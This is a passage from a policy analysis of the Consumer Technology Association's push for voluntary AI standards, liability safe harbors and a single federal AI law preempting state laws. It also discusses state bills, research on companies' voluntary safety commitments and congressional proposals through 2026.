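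Neither Colorado's defense nor Texas's would help the wristband maker against its injured customer, because she would sue under ordinary tort law. Colorado's defense applied to cases that the state attorney general brings, and Texas also leaves enforcement of its AI law to its attorney general.

Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont went further and would have blocked some product liability suits. They would also have required more of developers, who would have had to test and audit their systems in line with industry practice and send the attorney general a data sheet covering the training data, foreseeable risks and red-teaming results. Deployers would have needed only a risk management framework that incorporated outside standards. This approach is better for the public than self-certification, because an official could notice, before anyone got hurt, that the wristband's data came from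 young volunteers. It is also close to what the CTA warned NIST about, since companies would have to give test results to the government.

Two other bills dealt with questions Shapiro had left open. A Washington bill would presume that a company obeyed the law if it followed the NIST AI RMF or ISO 42001. A New York bill would let the attorney general designate acceptable standards in addition to NIST's.

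The CTA's national law would presumably override all of these state laws, including those that reward the behavior it wants to encourage.

### Whether the protection is worth its price

*Policy in Action*, from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, proposes to treat AI as a product and hold developers responsible, like other manufacturers, for unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. It also calls for risk management standards, so the center and the CTA agree that standards are useful, but they disagree over whether following one should excuse a company whose product hurts someone. The center cites Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told senators in 2024 that clear liability rules would give developers a reason to take care.

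The wristband example shows how strong that reason could be. In the earlier comparison, the worse band missed 80 falls a year and the better one missed 10. Suppose one missed fall in ten leads to an injury worth $300,000 in damages. The worse band would then cause $2.4 million in damages a year, and the better one $300,000. If better training data costs $1 million a year, a company that has to pay for every injury would avoid $2.1 million in damages by buying it. A company with full immunity would save nothing in damages, though it may still worry about losing customers.

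However, many injured people never sue. If only a third of them sued and won, the better data would save the company $700,000, and the company would have a financial reason to keep the worse band even without a safe harbor. A standard that required a 90% catch rate would then do more for safety than the threat of lawsuits, and legal protection might be justified if it got companies to adopt the standard. But CTA-2135 and the 2021 health care standard set no such minimum, so following them would not justify legal protection.

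The CTA argues for standards mainly because they can keep up with the technology, but the evidence for this is mixed. Its standard for monitoring health AI took about 20 months and still left out generative AI. Legislatures have trouble keeping up as well. Colorado's working group was proposing to rewrite the state's act less than two years after it passed.

Small firms have a stronger case for protection. A startup can go bankrupt defending a lawsuit that it would eventually win, so it needs a rule that ends weak cases early. Immunity does this, but an affirmative defense may not, because the company has to prove its compliance in court. The rules that protect injured people best are therefore the least useful to small firms. Self-certification is cheaper than an audit, but when the Consumer Technology Association surveyed its members in 2023, few thought the NIST AI Risk Management Framework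 was easy to apply. If small firms find it hardest to apply, a safe harbor could mostly benefit companies with large compliance departments.

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make a more general case for private standards. They concede that a democratic, expert and quick regulator that could enforce its rules cheaply would do better, but argue that no real institution can be all of these at once, because democratic procedures take time and the people who know a technology best often have interests that differ from the public's. They therefore compare standards with regulation as it exists, such as the European Union's AI Act. They conclude that standards are the best "second-best" option, because they draw on engineers' knowledge, adapt faster, work across borders and allow approaches to compete, which reveals the most effective one. They acknowledge that industry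 can capture the process and that nobody has to follow the standards, but think that good design and government support can make these problems manageable.

They are right that the failings of real regulators count too, and the FCC's trouble with the Cyber Trust Mark is a good example. But their argument supports only part of the CTA's framework. They favor open processes that can include civil society and academics, whereas the group that developed the CTA's 2021 health care standard had little patient representation. They also mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation, while the framework mixes the two. When standards are purely voluntary, a company that follows a bad one can still lose in court, which gives it a reason to want a better one. A safe harbor that covered private lawsuits would weaken or remove that incentive, so their case for private standards does not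 by itself justify legal immunity.

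## The case for self-regulation and one federal law, 2025 to 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with an administration that already agreed with much of what the CTA wanted. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and the White House asked the public what a new AI Action Plan should include.

In its March 2025 reply, the Consumer Technology Association asked for policies that "endorse self-regulation" or rely on existing industry standards. It said the government should consider new rules only when they are "absolutely necessary" and only after a cost-benefit analysis based on a public record. It wanted any such rules to cover particular risky uses of AI rather than apply broadly to systems or models.

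This is closer to an alternative to regulation than the CTA's 2023 framework, which would have made risk management a legal duty. The CTA later described the framework as giving businesses "the flexibility to adopt" risk management measures, and did not mention the duty.

The CTA still wanted its safe harbor, and gave the NIST AI RMF and ISO 42001 as examples of qualifying standards. It did not name any of its own standards there, which slightly eases the worry that its members would write the conditions for their own legal protection.

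The CTA also made an exception for frontier models. It asked for research into measuring their capabilities in areas related to national security, and for "narrowly tailored requirements" for models that have those capabilities. This departs from its preference for regulating uses over models, but the exception is sensible because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whatever its intended use.

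The CTA also wanted the administration to oppose foreign governments that require testing before a model's release, starting with Europe. This position is awkward because a rule that depends on a model's capabilities cannot work unless somebody tests the model. In later comments to the White House, in October, the association wrote that the country where a company is based should do any mandatory testing before release. That partly explains the position, since the CTA objected less to testing than to foreign governments doing it. Under its proposal, European regulators would have to rely on American tests of American models, but no federal law required such tests.

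### Two voluntary documents on a list of regulations

In its October 2025 comments, the Consumer Technology Association responded to a White House request to identify rules that were holding back AI. Its section on rescinding "outdated AI regulations" began with two nonbinding documents.

The CTA wanted the government to "formally dissolve or sunset" the promises that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, on matters such as safety testing and security, to remove ambiguity about their status. It also called for a revision of the NIST AI RMF to reflect Trump's priorities, and described this as urgent because state bills increasingly used the document as a "de-facto baseline and regulatory anchor". Yet in the same comments it proposed that companies aligned with the NIST AI RMF and NIST's cybersecurity framework "should be deemed compliant for AI governance purposes".

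One could read this as a retreat, with the CTA supporting voluntary norms only as long as they stay weak. In March the CTA had praised the NIST AI RMF for being flexible because it "is not binding". By October states were giving it legal force, and the CTA wanted it rewritten. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the companies intended to keep their promises to the White House until regulations on the same issues came into force. The CTA asked the government to end those promises although no such regulations were in place.

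The other reading is that the CTA has consistently wanted one federal version of the rules. It had been asking for legal protection based on the NIST AI RMF since June 2023, and it did not ask the government to withdraw the document. The administration's plan had already called for revising it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The status of the promises was also somewhat ambiguous, because Trump had revoked Biden's order without formally ending them.

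The second reading fits the NIST AI RMF better, because a group trying to avoid the framework would be unlikely to ask that following it count as compliance. Still, if the government weakened the framework and also accepted following it as compliance, companies would get the same protection for less work.

Interpreting this as a retreat is more convincing for the White House promises. A company can abandon a voluntary promise whenever it likes, but if the government dissolves the promise, the company doesn't have to explain why it stopped keeping it. The signatories included Google and Microsoft, whose work the CTA had cited in March as examples of its members' achievements.

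In 2023, Shapiro left open whether the safe harbor would protect companies from private lawsuits. In its October comments, the CTA asked for "safe harbor or affirmative defense provisions" as part of AI liability law, and said a company should be liable only when harm is clearly linked to its actions and to foreseeable risks within its control. This suggests that the protection would cover claims for damages, such as the one by the woman whose wristband missed her fall.

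In health care, the CTA wanted the government to endorse "industry-driven best practices" instead of rigid federal mandates for low-risk tools such as billing software. That is reasonable where a mistake does little harm. The CTA made the same argument about generative AI that writes to patients, if clinicians review the messages or patients get suitable disclosures. This is harder to accept because the association's two recent standards for health AI exclude generative AI. Its example of best practices was a set of principles on health data privacy.

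### Shapiro's campaign for a national law

In public, Shapiro talked less about standards and more about overriding the states. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Four weeks later, the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Focused on Advancing Pro-innovation AI Policy* (2025) reported that the group had called on Congress to pause state bills and set a national policy.

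In an October op-ed for the Washington Examiner, *Trump gets it right on AI* (2025), Shapiro praised the president for seeking a federal law that would supersede state regulation. He warned that Colorado would soon require large AI platforms "to test for every possible harmful use". This exaggerated Colorado's 2024 act, which required reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination by the systems it covered. In March, the CTA had even cited the act's legal defense for companies to support its own proposed safe harbor.

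On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In the Consumer Technology Association's *AI Regulation Must Happen at the Federal Level, CTA CEO Says* (2025), Shapiro welcomed the order as "breathing room" for companies and time for lawmakers to write a national policy. He wanted a "single, national standard", by which he meant a law. His statement did not address the technical standards that the CTA's committees write.

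In January 2026 the Consumer Technology Association (2026) urged a House subcommittee to "enshrine the national framework", in a statement that Shapiro and Kinsey Fabrizio signed.

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), published on March 20, recommended that Congress adopt most of what the CTA had asked for. Congress would create no new federal body to regulate AI, and would rely on existing regulators and "industry-led standards". It would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and states could not regulate the development of AI at all. States could still enforce general laws, such as those that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers. An ordinary negligence suit over a faulty wristband would therefore probably survive.

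But the recommendations do little to encourage companies to follow standards. They would stop states from penalizing developers when someone else uses a model to break the law, whether or not the developer followed any standard. Under the CTA's safe harbor, companies would at least have to do something to earn protection.

In its response the same day, *One Nation, One Rulebook, CTA Lauds Administration's National AI Framework* (2026), the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) did not raise this or mention industry-led standards. It focused on ending the "chaos of conflicting state AI laws", while agreeing that children need special protection and that harmful deepfakes should face regulation. By spring 2026, one federal law had become a higher priority in the CTA's public statements than the voluntary standards that were supposed to make most regulation unnecessary.

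In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Welcomes Dedicated Bipartisan Collaboration on AI Policy* (2026), Fabrizio, by then the association's chief executive, welcomed the sponsors' work and the goal of avoiding a patchwork of state laws, but did not endorse any particular provision.

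Meanwhile, the administration was intervening without a new law. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that the administration asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. The same month, it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models. A company might reasonably prefer the published, narrow requirements that the CTA had accepted in 2025 to such interventions. By September, tech chief executives were themselves calling for regulation (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

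### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The White House promises are the best test so far, because researchers have compared what companies promised with what they disclosed. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tests its models internally by attacking them. They looked for answers in documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

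The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, while Apple had the lowest at 13%. Scores also varied a lot between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermark AI-generated audio and images, or record their origin | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
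| Have testers attack models to find flaws | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights differ because the paper is inconsistent about whether Palantir scored zero or full marks. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

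A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. It does not prove that the company broke the promise, because only the commitment on public reporting promised such evidence. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects its weights, but it has no such reason to hide a reward for reporting flaws, since outsiders can't claim a reward they haven't heard of. The eight companies that scored zero on the commitment to offer such rewards probably did not keep it.

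In other ways the scores are generous. Eight companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking. Without those points, the overall average would be about 50%.

The CTA could find some support in these results. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Industry bodies may help companies keep their promises, but the forum's members include some of the world's largest technology companies and might have scored well without it. The researchers also did not measure what companies would have done if they had promised nothing. They acknowledged that there is still little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory AI policies work better.

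Later promises have a mixed record too. Twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks under commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but eight had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is stronger evidence of broken promises than a low score for security, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria and found the wording so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept their commitments.

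*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a more basic weakness: AI companies choose the risks and tests in their own commitments and can revise them alone. It also credits them with investing more in safety than any law required. A CTA standard is better here, since a company can't rewrite it alone and the committee has to answer objections. All this evidence is therefore about the wider voluntary approach, not the CTA's standards. But companies that claim to follow those standards don't have to show it publicly, which was the problem that mattered most in the White House study.

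### The patchwork argument and its critics

The CTA's main argument for preemption is that startups can't afford to comply with different laws in every state. In its March 2025 comments, it counted 781 AI bills in 47 state legislatures in the first 66 days of the year. But states enacted only 131 of the 1,134 bills that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, counted in 2025. CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Most of the total is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate doesn't measure what startups spend on compliance.

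Small firms can still face a real burden. If ten states each required the wristband maker to file a different risk report, and each report cost $15,000, the total of $150,000 would be 5% of revenue for a startup with $3 million in sales but trivial for a company with $10 billion. A single federal report would save the startup $135,000.

Having all ten states accept the same report would save the same amount. States move in that direction when they base their laws on the NIST AI RMF. The CTA told the White House that this trend made a revision urgent. In his op-ed, Shapiro also quoted Trump's warning that under 50 sets of laws, "the most restrictive one will be the one that rules". If so, companies would in effect face one strict rulebook, and the complaint would be more about strictness than about differences between state laws.

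The patchwork argument supports a uniform law but gives no reason to make that law weak. Many critics of preemption want federal rules too. In June 2026, more than 130 organizations signed a letter against the Great American AI Act. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026) quoted the letter: "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the bill would turn the existing floor into a "federal ceiling", according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption.

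The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects to the president's role and has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, though Congress can override one. Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wanted to ensure that AI labs make decisions in the public interest.

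These critics attacked the bill, the executive order or self-regulation in general, not the CTA, and direct criticism of its AI proposals is hard to find. The letter's argument still applies to those proposals, because the CTA wanted to override all state AI regulations in exchange for federal duties that leave most details to companies.

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws, but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The CTA should find a bill like this attractive if its main concern is the patchwork of state laws, but should oppose it if it mainly wants self-regulation.

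The House's FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would do less for the CTA's small members. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than a wristband needs. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding new obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but startups would still face most of the patchwork of state laws.

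As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general AI law or overridden the states' AI laws. Trahan announced on November 19 that the FRONTIER Act would change to let more protective state laws survive, Broadband Breakfast reported. The next Congress is more open to strict rules, but Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.
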